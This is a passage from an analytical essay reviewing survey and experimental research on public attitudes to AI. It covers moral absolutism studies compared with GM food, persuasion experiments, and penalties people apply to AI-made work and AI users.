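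Some of the gap between countries may come from survey method. Most Americans on Pew's panel answer online with no interviewer present, which may make them look more negative than people elsewhere who spoke to an interviewer. Translation may matter too, since the word used for "concerned" may be stronger or weaker in another language. These effects are unlikely, however, to account for the whole 21-point gap between Americans and Germans.

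In 2025, a typical Republican and a typical Democrat were closer to each other on AI than either was to a typical German. This suggests that political outlook doesn't fix people's view of AI, though it doesn't make Americans and Germans irreconcilable blocs, because they don't compete for control of the same government. Left-wing voters in Spain and Poland are far less hostile to AI than left-wing voters in the United States, even though the technology is the same. The difference must come from each country's circumstances or public debate, both of which can change.

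## Is the opposition a moral conviction? Studies that compare AI with modified food and vaccines

People's views of AI evidently depend on where they live, but an opinion picked up from their surroundings can still become impossible to change. Refusal to change one's mind is the last of the four tests for irreconcilable blocs, and ordinary polls reveal little about it. Suppose two people oppose letting AI systems sentence criminals. One thinks the systems make too many mistakes and would accept them if they became as reliable as a good judge. The other thinks only a human being may send another to prison. Both would tell a pollster they were opposed, but better software could persuade only the first.

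The second person has what psychologists call a moral conviction, a belief that something is fundamentally right or wrong. Researchers detect such convictions with questions from earlier work on "protected" or "sacred" values, which people refuse to trade for money or other practical benefits. Much of the evidence on technology comes from studies of GM food.

### Three questions about modified food

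In a survey of Americans, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, asked whether people opposed the genetic engineering of plants and animals. They also asked whether people agreed with three statements, each of which tests for a different mark of a moral conviction:

- Consequence insensitivity: the practice should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".
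- Quantity insensitivity: allowing a little of it is just as wrong as allowing twice as much.
- Universalism: it would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was not.

The researchers classed opponents as "absolutists" if they agreed with the first statement. The other two statements served as a check, and 80% of participants gave the same answer to all three.

The survey company recruited 1,022 adults in the summer of 2013 to match the population on age, gender and income. The researchers dropped those who failed attention checks, then another 56 who said both that they did not oppose genetic engineering and that the law should ban it. Of the remaining 803, 64% were opponents. Absolutists made up 71% of the opponents and 46% of the 803. Absolutists found the thought of eating GM food more disgusting than other opponents did. Scott and colleagues concluded that arguments about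 risks and benefits would not influence many opponents.

For *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) put such questions to nationally representative samples in France, Germany and the United States, 1,599 people in all. Of those who opposed GM food, 93.1% in France, 87.4% in Germany and 81.3% in the United States were consequence-insensitive. Consequence-insensitive opponents thought the issue more important than other opponents did, were less willing to eat GM food and were more willing to join activism against it. Agreement with the statement therefore reflects more than a liking for strongly worded answers.

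### The same questions about AI

Inbar also co-wrote *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* with Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and others. The working paper applies this method to AI and contains a study of news headlines, three surveys and a follow-up that measured behaviour.

The team measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, according to its summary, which the blog Marginal Revolution reposted as *The moralization of artificial intelligence*. Headlines about AI were about as moralised as those about GM food and vaccines, and ranked slightly higher than either in the summary. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

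This is weaker evidence of public feeling than it looks, because editors write headlines. Tone also varies by outlet, so a different mix of newspapers might have given AI a different rank. PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a study in which *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* were more negative about AI than *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Daily Mail*. The headline study also compares AI at its most newsworthy with GM food, whose fiercest arguments were almost 20 years old by 2018. Vaccines are a better match, because the pandemic fell in the middle of the study period.

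In surveys, representative samples of Americans were asked about several uses of AI, including AI-generated art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. The share who opposed a use outright ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use. Most of these opponents held their view regardless of the consequences, and most also showed the other two marks of a moral conviction.

An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* had a less uniform result. Most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI, but not for the fourth use, apparently chatbots. If it was chatbots, opposition was least rigid for the kind of AI that people were most likely to have tried.

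The researchers also tested whether people had separate attitudes to each use of AI or one attitude to AI in general. They used structural equation models, which estimate how well a few underlying traits explain the correlations among many answers. A model with one trait fitted best, so someone who moralises AI art also tends to moralise legal AI. The researchers interpret this as a general moral sentiment that comes before any weighing of particular risks, and they regard the practical reasons that opponents usually gave as justifications for it.

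The first part of that interpretation is better supported than the second. One shared trait could come from an initial gut reaction, but it could equally come from a general distrust of AI companies, which would lower a person's opinion of every use. Practical reasons aren't necessarily excuses, either. A person may think that training an image generator on artists' work without permission is wrong and also that the pictures are poor.

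For the last study, the team went back to participants from two of the surveys, 75 days after one and 573 days after the other, and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. A moralisation score one standard deviation higher was associated with 42% less AI use. For example, if people with an average score used AI for 50 items in 100, those one standard deviation above the average would use it for about 29.

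That is impressive for a questionnaire that some people had answered 19 months earlier. It is good evidence that the questions measure something stable that people act on. But the score may also reflect other things that keep people away from AI, such as doubts about its accuracy or lack of practice with it. A 42% fall still leaves a good deal of use, so the people who use AI less are not necessarily refusing it altogether.

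### How large is the fixed group?

The share of opponents who would not change their minds can sound alarming even when few people are opposed. The fourth test therefore uses their share of the whole population, which is the share opposed multiplied by the share of opponents who would not change their minds. For GM food, the figures appeared in Inbar, Scott and Rozin's 2019 conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, and match the percentages published in 2025.

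| | Opposed | Of those, unmoved by consequences | Unmoved opponents as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food, France | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| GM food, Germany | 83% | 87% | 73% |
| GM food, United States | 65% | 81% | 53% |
| AI in the United States, most-opposed use | 44% | more than half | 22–44% |
| AI in the United States, least-opposed use | 6% | more than half | 3–6% |

The ranges for AI are wide because "most opponents" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. If opponents of AI were as rigid as American opponents of GM food, fixed opponents would make up about 36% of the public for the most-opposed use of AI and 5% for the least-opposed. By this measure, AI has a much smaller core of fixed opponents than GM food had, even in the United States. Inzlicht, introducing an essay by Oldemburgo de Mello, likewise describes the people who moralise AI as a minority,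 however loud.

The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable because respondents judged GM food as a whole but AI one use at a time. If they had been asked about "AI" in general, they might have thought of killer robots or of spelling correction, and the fixed group could have been larger or smaller.

The American figure for GM food also suggests that such answers can be a poor guide to behaviour. Although the survey classed 53% of Americans as absolute opponents, American farmers planted GM crops on a huge scale and nearly everyone ate them, without a revolt like Europe's. Many shoppers probably did not know what they were eating, and others may have cared less at the supermarket than when answering the questionnaire.

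### Do absolutists mean what they say?

Critics of the GM food research think its key statement asks people to imagine something they cannot. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, ask readers whether the law should ban child prostitution however great its benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes because they can't picture child prostitution without harm to children, so their answer doesn't show that they are indifferent to harm. Gray and Schein also looked for a pamphlet, book or website that condemned GM food while admitting that it had benefits, but found none.

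Gray and Schein then reanalysed the data from the 2013 survey. If absolutists disregarded consequences, their support for restrictions on GM food should have been only weakly linked to how risky they thought it was. The link was stronger among absolutists (0.56, where 0 means no link) than among the rest (0.41). Disgust had almost no link with absolutists' support for restrictions after accounting for perceived risk and anger. They conclude that the absolutism is "empty", meaning that people describe their own reasoning wrongly.

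Scott and colleagues had already raised another possible explanation for the correlation. People who reject GM food on principle may come to believe that it is dangerous because they reject it. A single survey can't show whether the belief or the opposition came first, and the same uncertainty applies to people who give practical reasons for disliking AI.

*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* reports five new studies of people who agree with the key statement. Many of them did not understand it or could not give a valid answer. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer it properly, the share of absolutists fell to nearly zero. Most opponents were willing to welcome GM food after the researchers helped them imagine a world in which it was safe and useful.

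This seriously weakens the idea that half of Americans hold an unconditional principle about GM food. The 56 contradictory answers in the 2013 survey already suggested that some people found the questions confusing. The claim that these opponents are hard to persuade is less affected. A woman who can't conceive of safe GM food probably won't believe a scientist who says it is safe, whether or not she objects on principle. Evidence from someone she trusts could eventually persuade her if her objection depends on harm, but only a moral argument could if it is a matter of principle.

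In their 2019 talk, Inbar and colleagues also reported that 9% to 31% of absolutists changed their minds after reading a counter-argument about GM food, depending on the argument. The one that answered the moral objection changed the most minds. Some of those people may have answered carelessly the first time, but this is still a large share for a group who had just said that no benefit could sway them.

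All these criticisms should apply to the AI surveys, which use the same kind of statement. Opponents of AI art are probably no better than opponents of GM tomatoes at imagining a hypothetical future. The grading task addresses part of the criticism by showing that survey answers predict behaviour, but it doesn't show that evidence would fail to change that behaviour.

### Are supporters any more flexible?

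Two sides can't be reconciled only if both refuse to change their position, and researchers have mostly tested the opponents. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof tested both sides of the German argument over GM food in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (2023). They surveyed 636 adults from an online panel and gave supporters reversed versions of the three statements, such as that the law should allow GM plants however great the risks and however small the benefits.

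Opponents agreed with an average of 2.29 of the three statements and supporters with 1.42. The gap remained when the researchers compared people with equally strong opinions. Moderate opponents of GM food, for instance, averaged 1.97 and moderate supporters 1.44. Asked hypothetically, 35% of opponents and 24% of supporters were willing to give five euros to a campaign on their side.

Opponents were more rigid on average, but supporters still agreed with about 1.5 of the statements, the average you would expect if they had tossed a coin for each one. Either a fair number of supporters were absolutists too, or many people agree with such statements without thinking hard about them. If the second is true, part of the rigidity that researchers find among opponents probably comes from the questions too.

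For AI, the published results on insensitivity are about opponents. Enthusiasts could be asked the equivalent question of whether companies should be free to develop AI no matter how great its risks turn out to be. Some would certainly agree, and until we know how many, it would be unfair to treat stubbornness as a trait of critics in particular.

### When refusing to trade is reasonable

People refuse some trade-offs for good reasons, so an "insensitive" answer is not necessarily a failure of reasoning. In the 2013 survey, Scott and colleagues also asked about fishing methods that kill dolphins, and 72% of participants were absolutist opponents. Few people would call that a sign of a society in crisis. Many people also believe that selling human organs is wrong even if a market would leave everybody better off.

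Research on gene editing gives another reason for caution. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of public opinion in the United States and Canada, starts from the premise that supporters of genetic engineering tend to assume the public will accept it after learning of all the benefits. It also discusses "taboo trade-offs", questions that people decline to answer because they find the choice itself repugnant. Someone who refuses to say how much money would justify cloning a dead singer's voice may likewise understand the question and object to the choice.

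People can also hold a principle without ignoring consequences entirely. Jauernig and colleagues draw on the philosopher McConnell, who distinguishes moral theories that give consequences some weight from absolutist ones that give them none. A novelist might hold that developers need permission to train on her books and still accept an exception for a medical model that saved lives. She has a moral conviction, but she would reject the key statement if she thought of that case and might agree with it otherwise.

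In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that an unconditional moral objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is, given what is known about AI. For GM food, the answer to that question is fairly clear where safety is concerned. Scott and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of members of a large American scientific association thought GM food safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. Someone who insists that it is dangerous is disagreeing with settled evidence.

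There is no comparable agreement about AI. Some of its developers warn that it could end in catastrophe, and the technology changes from one year to the next. Inzlicht, by contrast, calls AI "normal technology" in introducing another essay by Oldemburgo de Mello, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026). Opponents who say that no benefit would change their minds may partly mean that they don't believe the promised benefits, or don't expect to share in them. Researchers can't use the survey statement to tell these people apart from those who oppose AI on principle, whatever its benefits.

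### Which uses people reject

Other research suggests that opposition to AI depends mainly on its consequences, at least for work. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard asked 2,357 US adults about a sample of 940 occupations, in a study that the Harvard Business School AI Institute describes in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants rated each occupation twice, first with AI as it was and then with an AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations that the public supported automating rose from 30% to 58%.

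A small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off limits however good the AI was. Friis and Riley call this resistance on principle, as distinct from resistance to poor performance. That so few jobs were off limits seems to conflict with the finding that most opponents are unmoved, but Friis and Riley asked about ordinary jobs as well as sensitive ones. The AI moralisation surveys included romantic companions and legal tools, which people may treat more like therapy than like data entry. Friis and Riley also asked people to imagine a better AI, and workers who accepted automation on a questionnaire might feel differently when it arrived.

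*Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of particular uses. It covered 100 uses and 589 Americans, chosen from an online panel to match the population on sex, age and politics. Each person rated 12 uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

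Participants also ticked whether each use was risky, brought someone a benefit, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability. Eriksson and colleagues then tried to predict each use's average rating from the share of participants who ticked each quality. For the 40 uses in personal life, their formula starts at 3.90 and adds 2.72 times the share who ticked benefit. It then subtracts 1.59 times the share who ticked unnatural, 1.16 times the share for dishonest, 1.04 times the share for risky and 0.11 times the share for reduced accountability.

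If 60% of people think a use is beneficial, 40% unnatural, 20% risky, 10% dishonest and 20% bad for accountability, the formula gives it a score of 4.55, on the acceptable side of the midpoint of 4. If only 30% saw a benefit, the score would be 3.73, on the unacceptable side. For uses by organisations, benefit counted for much less, and dishonesty and unnaturalness counted for more.

Across all 100 uses, the five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average ratings, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. People therefore weigh consequences, but they also object to deceit and unnaturalness in themselves. Some of the accuracy may come from people who disliked a use and so ticked every bad quality. When the researchers corrected for this by giving equal weight to people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the 91.4% fell to 46.6%, which is still substantial.

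The 91.4% also describes average ratings, not individual ones. Differences between the uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in single ratings, and the rest came from differences between people and from inconsistent answers. This helps to reconcile Eriksson and colleagues' results with the single underlying attitude in the AI moralisation study. For example, everyone could rate AI romance three points worse than AI spellchecking, while some people rate both uses one point lower than others do. The single attitude would reflect the one-point difference between people, which can exist alongside the larger difference between uses.

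People who accepted a use of AI and people who rejected it largely agreed about how risky it was compared with other uses (a correlation of 0.69), but they agreed much less about which uses were beneficial (0.20). Supporters and opponents thus seem to differ mainly over whether anyone gains. That disagreement is about facts as much as values, and the facts can change as people try the tools or see what happens to their workplaces.

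It is less certain that experience changes minds. People with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable, with a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. Eriksson and colleagues describe experience as a mechanism for changing attitudes. But they questioned each person only once, so people may have approved of AI before they used it, as with the AI users in Gallup's poll.

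### AI or technology in general?

Some people may moralise AI because they distrust modern technology as a whole. In *AI, Social Media, and the Politics of Anti-technology*, Zilinsky and Zeitzoff developed a scale that measures attitudes to social media, attitudes to AI and worries about modern life. In two samples of Americans, the three formed one general attitude to technology. People who scored high on the scale differed from others in their views on technology policy and were more likely to support confrontational action against technology companies.

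If so, part of the opposition to AI is older than ChatGPT and might have been directed at whatever new technology came next, much as Orben's cycle of technology panics would predict. This general distrust might explain who was most ready to turn against AI, but it can't explain why American opinion of AI worsened so quickly in 2023, unless Americans turned against technology as a whole at the same time.

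## Experiments: what moves opinion, and how people treat those who use AI

Surveys show that people who use AI like it more than people who don't, but they can't show whether using it changed anyone's mind. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning people to read a text, try a tool, or do neither, and then comparing their answers. Because the groups are random, any difference too large to be chance must come from the text or the tool. If opponents of AI refuse to change their minds, reading the text or trying the tool should hardly change their answers.

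### Three speeches by an invented politician

For the largest of these experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy through online panels. They finished on 4 November 2024, the day before the US presidential election. Most participants read one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, who either forecast new jobs and promised to support AI (optimistic), forecast fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers (pessimistic), or called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy (balanced).

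Of the 3,304 people who read no statement, two-thirds already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows by how many percentage points each statement changed the answers.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
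|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The petitions matched the three statements. Among people willing to sign, about 36% of those who had read no statement chose the balanced petition, compared with about 42% of those who had read the balanced statement. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less likely to act and reduces polarisation, which may be why few parties had campaigned on it.

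The first half of that conclusion is too broad, because the pessimistic statement did not discourage people from signing a petition. A politician who warned of job losses would have won support for intervention without losing potential activists. The second half describes which petition people preferred, not how far apart their opinions were. Only about 3% of the sample went on to sign a petition on the website.

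The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mainly among people who were initially optimistic. This is good evidence that people do not generally refuse to listen. But reading a statement increased polarisation among people over 65, people neither working nor studying, people who disliked technology and people in jobs highly exposed to AI. The researchers compared many groups, so some of these exceptions may be due to chance, but the last two groups probably care more than most about AI.

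When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, none of the effects on policy preferences had lasted. Reading one short statement is a weak stimulus compared with months of campaigning, and Trump's election and the fall of the German government both happened between the two surveys.

Other researchers expect AI to be easier to exploit politically. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. They divided respondents into four groups by what they expected AI to do to jobs and prices, and these beliefs correlated with existing political preferences. This is compatible with the results of Battiston and colleagues, whose fictitious politician belonged to no party, so their experiment tested whether an argument divides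 people rather than whether people follow their own side.

### An office task with ChatGPT

Trying AI may change opinion differently from reading about it. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave three office tasks to 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

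The researchers had predicted that people who used ChatGPT would fear more for their jobs and think worse of AI. But the users were no more likely to think that technology, or somebody better at using it, would replace them. They were also more likely to see AI as good for themselves and for society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it.

This experiment is better evidence that using AI improves opinions of it than the gap between users and non-users in Gallup's poll, because the participants did not choose whether to use the tool. But everyone already had an account, so the experiment left out people who refuse to try ChatGPT. The median participant finished the survey in 28 minutes, and the tasks suited a chatbot. Years of using AI at work, seeing its mistakes and hearing news of layoffs, could have a different effect. A good first experience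 may improve opinions of AI even while other events make the public more negative, as they did in the United States.

Participants who used ChatGPT also became more supportive of progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these participants expected to benefit from AI but thought others would lose, and wanted the government to help those people. The researchers had predicted the change in policy views but not this explanation, so it needs a separate test. Battiston and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention without making people more worried about their own jobs.

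### AI's electricity use

Arguments about the environment can also change opinion. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, divided 2,142 American adults into five groups. Two groups read that AI reduces energy use, for example in buildings, and two read that its electricity use rivals that of whole countries. In each pair, one group's text came from a scientist and the other's from a news outlet. The fifth group read nothing.

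Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The group that read nothing averaged 8.5. The favourable text raised the average by 20.5 points, to about 29, and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29.4 points, to about −21. The gap between the two averages was about 50 points, a quarter of the scale. The source of the text made almost no difference. The unfavourable text lowered ratings by 30.4 points when it came from a news outlet and 28.4 when it came from a scientist.

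Views on regulation moved much less. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, which averaged 42 on the same kind of scale, rose by 5 points after the unfavourable text and fell by 4 after the favourable one, though the fall could be chance. Support for government subsidies for heating and cooling systems that use AI rose more, by 15 points, after the favourable text, perhaps because that text was about saving energy in buildings.

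The unfavourable text also affected opinions that had little to do with the environment. It lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points and their intention to use AI by 9.3. The favourable text, which was mostly about energy efficiency in buildings, changed neither, but it made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. Brodeur and colleagues think consumers group very different technologies together as "AI". If so, a complaint about a data centre's electricity use could also lower someone's opinion of chatbots.

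Unlike the favourable text, the unfavourable one was about AI in general, which may be why its effects spread further. Participants answered straight after reading, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effects last. The messenger had only a weak effect, but the messengers were a scientist and a journalist, who don't speak for a party. A party leader might have more influence.

### Precedents from nanotechnology and fracking

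Balanced information can make people disagree more. In 2009 the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues published an experiment on nanotechnology, which most Americans knew little about. Some participants read a short, balanced account of its possible benefits and risks, and others read nothing. The second group saw nanotechnology in much the same way, whatever their cultural outlook. Among those who read the account, people who valued individual freedom and traditional hierarchy saw mostly benefits, while people who valued equality and community saw mostly risks. Kahan calls this "cultural cognition", the tendency to accept evidence that fits the values of one's own group and discount the rest.

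This pattern did not appear in Battiston and colleagues' experiment on AI. The balanced statement drew people towards the balanced petition, and the statements had similar effects on people of different political ideologies. That may be because these values do not clearly lead people to support or oppose AI. Someone who values free enterprise may admire AI companies but fear for their job or privacy. The results could also differ because the nanotechnology text gave people information about something new to them, whereas by late 2024 most people had been hearing about AI for two years. If AI had already divided people by outlook, one more text might have added little to the division.

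*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a newer experiment, tests the role of group identity more directly. Its registered plan is to have 600 to 800 people think about an economic group they belong to, a cultural group, or neither, then give their views on AI policy and divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of technology. Data collection was due to end on 1 November 2026. If those who think about a cultural group disagree more, that would suggest AI could divide people as nanotechnology did.

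The second precedent shows that damage to trust can be repaired. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2015 experiment by Bolsen and Druckman that asked people about fracking, which extracts oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock, and carbon nanotubes, which are microscopic tubes of carbon. Scientific information increased support for the technologies. Politicised information, which uses scientific uncertainty to cast doubt on the science for political reasons, reduced it. But support recovered if the researchers warned people about such information, corrected it, or asked them to judge the evidence evenhandedly.

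Researchers have tested something like the first half of this pattern for AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. ChatGPT was less persuasive when a short message had told participants that it was politically biased against them. The study concerns trust in a chatbot's arguments, not support for AI, but it suggests that a politician can weaken that trust with very little effort. It is not yet known whether a correction would restore it.

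### Does a party cue change views on AI policy?

No published experiment seems to have tested how people's support for an AI policy, such as a halt to data-centre building, changes when they are told which party supports it. It is therefore unclear how much of the recent gap between Democrats and Republicans comes from people following party leaders.

In the nearest experiment, reported in *Ad Machina*, researchers asked about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024 whether AI should set interest rates instead of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had appointed its chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link him to either party. Support for handing the decision to AI was higher when people learned that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. Distrust of political opponents can therefore make AI more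 acceptable. The experiment doesn't show how people respond when their opponents promote AI.

Experiments on other issues suggest that party cues matter most once the parties are clearly opposed. Pate and colleagues describe a 2013 study by James Druckman and others about oil drilling and a bill to help young immigrants. Participants moved towards their party's position only when the researchers presented the parties as polarised on the issue. Since voters don't yet connect AI firmly with either party, party cues about it may still be weak.

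Knowing what a policy would do may make people less likely to rely on party cues. In an experiment reported in NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, clear information about a policy had this effect, but encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference. Asking people to be evenhanded did help in Bolsen and Druckman's study. Perhaps prompts help people who already have good information to use it better, but are of little use to people who know only which party supports a policy.

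### The penalty for AI-made writing

The third test for irreconcilable blocs is hostility between the sides. Experiments come closest to measuring it by testing how people judge work made with AI and the people who use it.

The largest series of experiments is about creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. In most of them, participants rated a poem or story that ChatGPT had written. The researchers told some participants that a person had written it and others that AI had. Because the text was the same, any difference in ratings must come from the label.

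Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that ratings were 6.2% lower on average when people thought AI was involved, enough to lower a score of 5 out of 7 to about 4.7. This small effect remained when the researchers gave the AI a name and a face, told readers about its abilities or presented it as a tool used by people. In one experiment, the texts were prize-winning stories by human writers from 2018 to 2022. Saying that the author had used AI lowered their ratings as much as saying that AI had written them alone.

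The team's first report, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), had found no meaningful effect. One possible reason for the change is that ChatGPT was still a novelty in March 2023. The later experiments also used many more participants, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

Authenticity seems to explain the penalty best. Readers thought the AI-labelled writing was less authentic, and the label's effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for this. But people rated authenticity and quality in the same sitting, so their dislike of a story may have influenced both ratings. In an experiment that let participants give up ten cents to read another piece, the AI label made no detectable difference to how many did so.

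Readers can rate a story lower because of its AI label without disliking people who support AI. A reader may value a poem as an expression of somebody's grief and feel cheated to learn that nobody was grieving, but may still have friends who use ChatGPT and may use it for letters. If the penalty came from hostility between two camps, it should be concentrated in one of them. The experiments averaged over all readers, and the researchers found no consistent difference between those who were familiar with AI tools and those who weren't.

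### Paying to punish AI users

Judgements of people who use AI are closer to hostility. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) summarises studies in which people judged workers who used AI, or admitted using it, to be lazier, less competent and less trustworthy. In one, the software company Atlassian found that employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even for work of the same quality. The organisation's culture affected the size of this penalty.

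*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) tested whether people would pay to act on such judgements. In the first phase, workers counted small pictures in five grids and earned a £1 bonus for getting all five right. Some could press a button to see an LLM's answer, which was always correct. In the second phase, 491 British adults each received 40 pence, which they could keep or spend on reducing the workers' bonuses, by five pence for each penny spent. They gained nothing by spending it.

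Each participant made this choice for 13 workers. In some cases they saw how often the worker had actually used the LLM, and in others only what the worker reported. The table shows the average share of the bonus participants destroyed.

| Grids solved with the LLM | Participants saw actual use | Participants saw reported use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
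| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants also destroyed 9.8% of the bonus of workers who had no access to an LLM, so some people will harm a stranger in this game for no apparent reason. Workers who relied entirely on the LLM lost about 26 percentage points more. Participants paid only about 7 pence to destroy 36 pence. Half of them destroyed no more than 20% of the bonus of a worker who relied entirely on the LLM, so a harsher minority raised the average. Workers who said they had never used the LLM lost slightly more than workers whom participants could see had not used it, probably because some participants suspected them of lying.

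Niszczota and Grützner did not compare AI with another kind of help, such as a calculator or a friend's answers, so participants may have been punishing an easily earned bonus rather than the use of AI. The researchers explain the result mainly by the belief that pay should match effort. Counting pictures is also an odd task for an LLM, and people may be more tolerant of a colleague who uses one to draft a report. Even so, the results show that disapproval of AI users can go beyond low ratings.

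Regular LLM users increased the punishment less steeply as a worker's use rose, which is a small sign of a divide between them and other people. But in another experiment, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), AI users also judged each other harshly. Workers relied on AI less when a manager who would evaluate them could see it. Some of these workers later ranked 20 others by how well they expected them to do in a second job, and earned more for accurate rankings. They could see each person's accuracy and use of AI in the first job. They gave accuracy the most weight, but someone ten percentage points less accurate could still rank higher by relying less on AI.

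These workers had used AI themselves and knew what it was like to have a manager judge them for it, so it would be strange to call them an anti-AI camp. They were paid for accurate predictions, so they may also have been making a reasonable guess that people who rely on AI are less skilled. Thinking someone is less skilled is different from disliking them, though it can hurt them just as much.

### AI in political campaigns

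Campaigns that use AI face a similar penalty. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain in February and March 2026. Each participant named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to contact them. Participants were randomly assigned to read that the contact would come from a human campaigner or a chatbot, and that its purpose was to inform or to persuade.

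On seven-point scales, people found campaign contact through a chatbot less acceptable than contact through a person, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it, by 0.55 and 0.48 points. In both countries, though, they were just as willing to talk to the chatbot as to the human campaigner. Participants only imagined the contact. An explicit attempt to persuade them also lowered their opinion of the campaign, so part of what they disliked was political pressure, whether or not it involved AI.

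The penalty was larger among people who already saw AI as risky, so general attitudes to AI affect how people judge those who use it. But participants were judging a campaign for sending a machine to talk to them, and they might react quite differently to a neighbour who likes chatbots.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also asked how warmly participants felt towards people with opposing opinions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages were rather cold, at 36 in the United States and 37 in Britain. The question was not about opinions on AI, so the averages don't measure how AI's supporters and opponents feel about each other. In the United States, people with colder feelings towards their opponents penalised the use of AI more on most outcomes.

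### The missing measure of warmth

No published study seems to have measured how warmly supporters and opponents of AI feel towards each other. The claim that they form irreconcilable camps needs this evidence, because the experiments on AI users show that people think less of colleagues who use AI, but not what enthusiastic users think of colleagues who refuse to. Affective polarisation also means favouring one's own side, and none of these experiments tested whether people who avoid AI feel loyal to each other.

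Researchers have already measured affective polarisation outside party politics. Shoai (2025), in *Intergroup Hostility in the Public Sphere*, reviewed 458 publications on the subject and found that nearly a third applied the concept to other divides, including differences of opinion. *Heated Opinions. Issue-Based Affective Polarization over Climate Change* compared people in six European countries who wanted stricter climate protection with people who put economic growth first. It found significant hostility in every country, but not equally on both sides. People who favoured climate protection were clearly warm towards their own side and cold towards the other.

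A similar survey on AI could ask people to rate those who use AI and those who refuse to. Suppose refusers rated other refusers at 70 degrees and users at 40, while users rated other users at 65 and refusers at 55. The gap would be 30 degrees for refusers and 10 for users, so most of the hostility would come from refusers. In 2016, the average American's ratings of the two main parties differed by about 41 degrees.

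The survey would also have to separate feelings about AI from feelings about party. Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, so a Democrat may dislike AI's supporters only because they seem likely to be Republicans. Researchers could avoid this by describing imaginary people and randomly varying both their party and their view of AI, as the scholarship experiment did with applicants' party and grades. If a Democrat rated a fellow Democrat who loves AI almost as warmly as one who refuses to use it, opinion on AI would matter little to how people treat each other.

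## What people do: use, votes, protest and online argument

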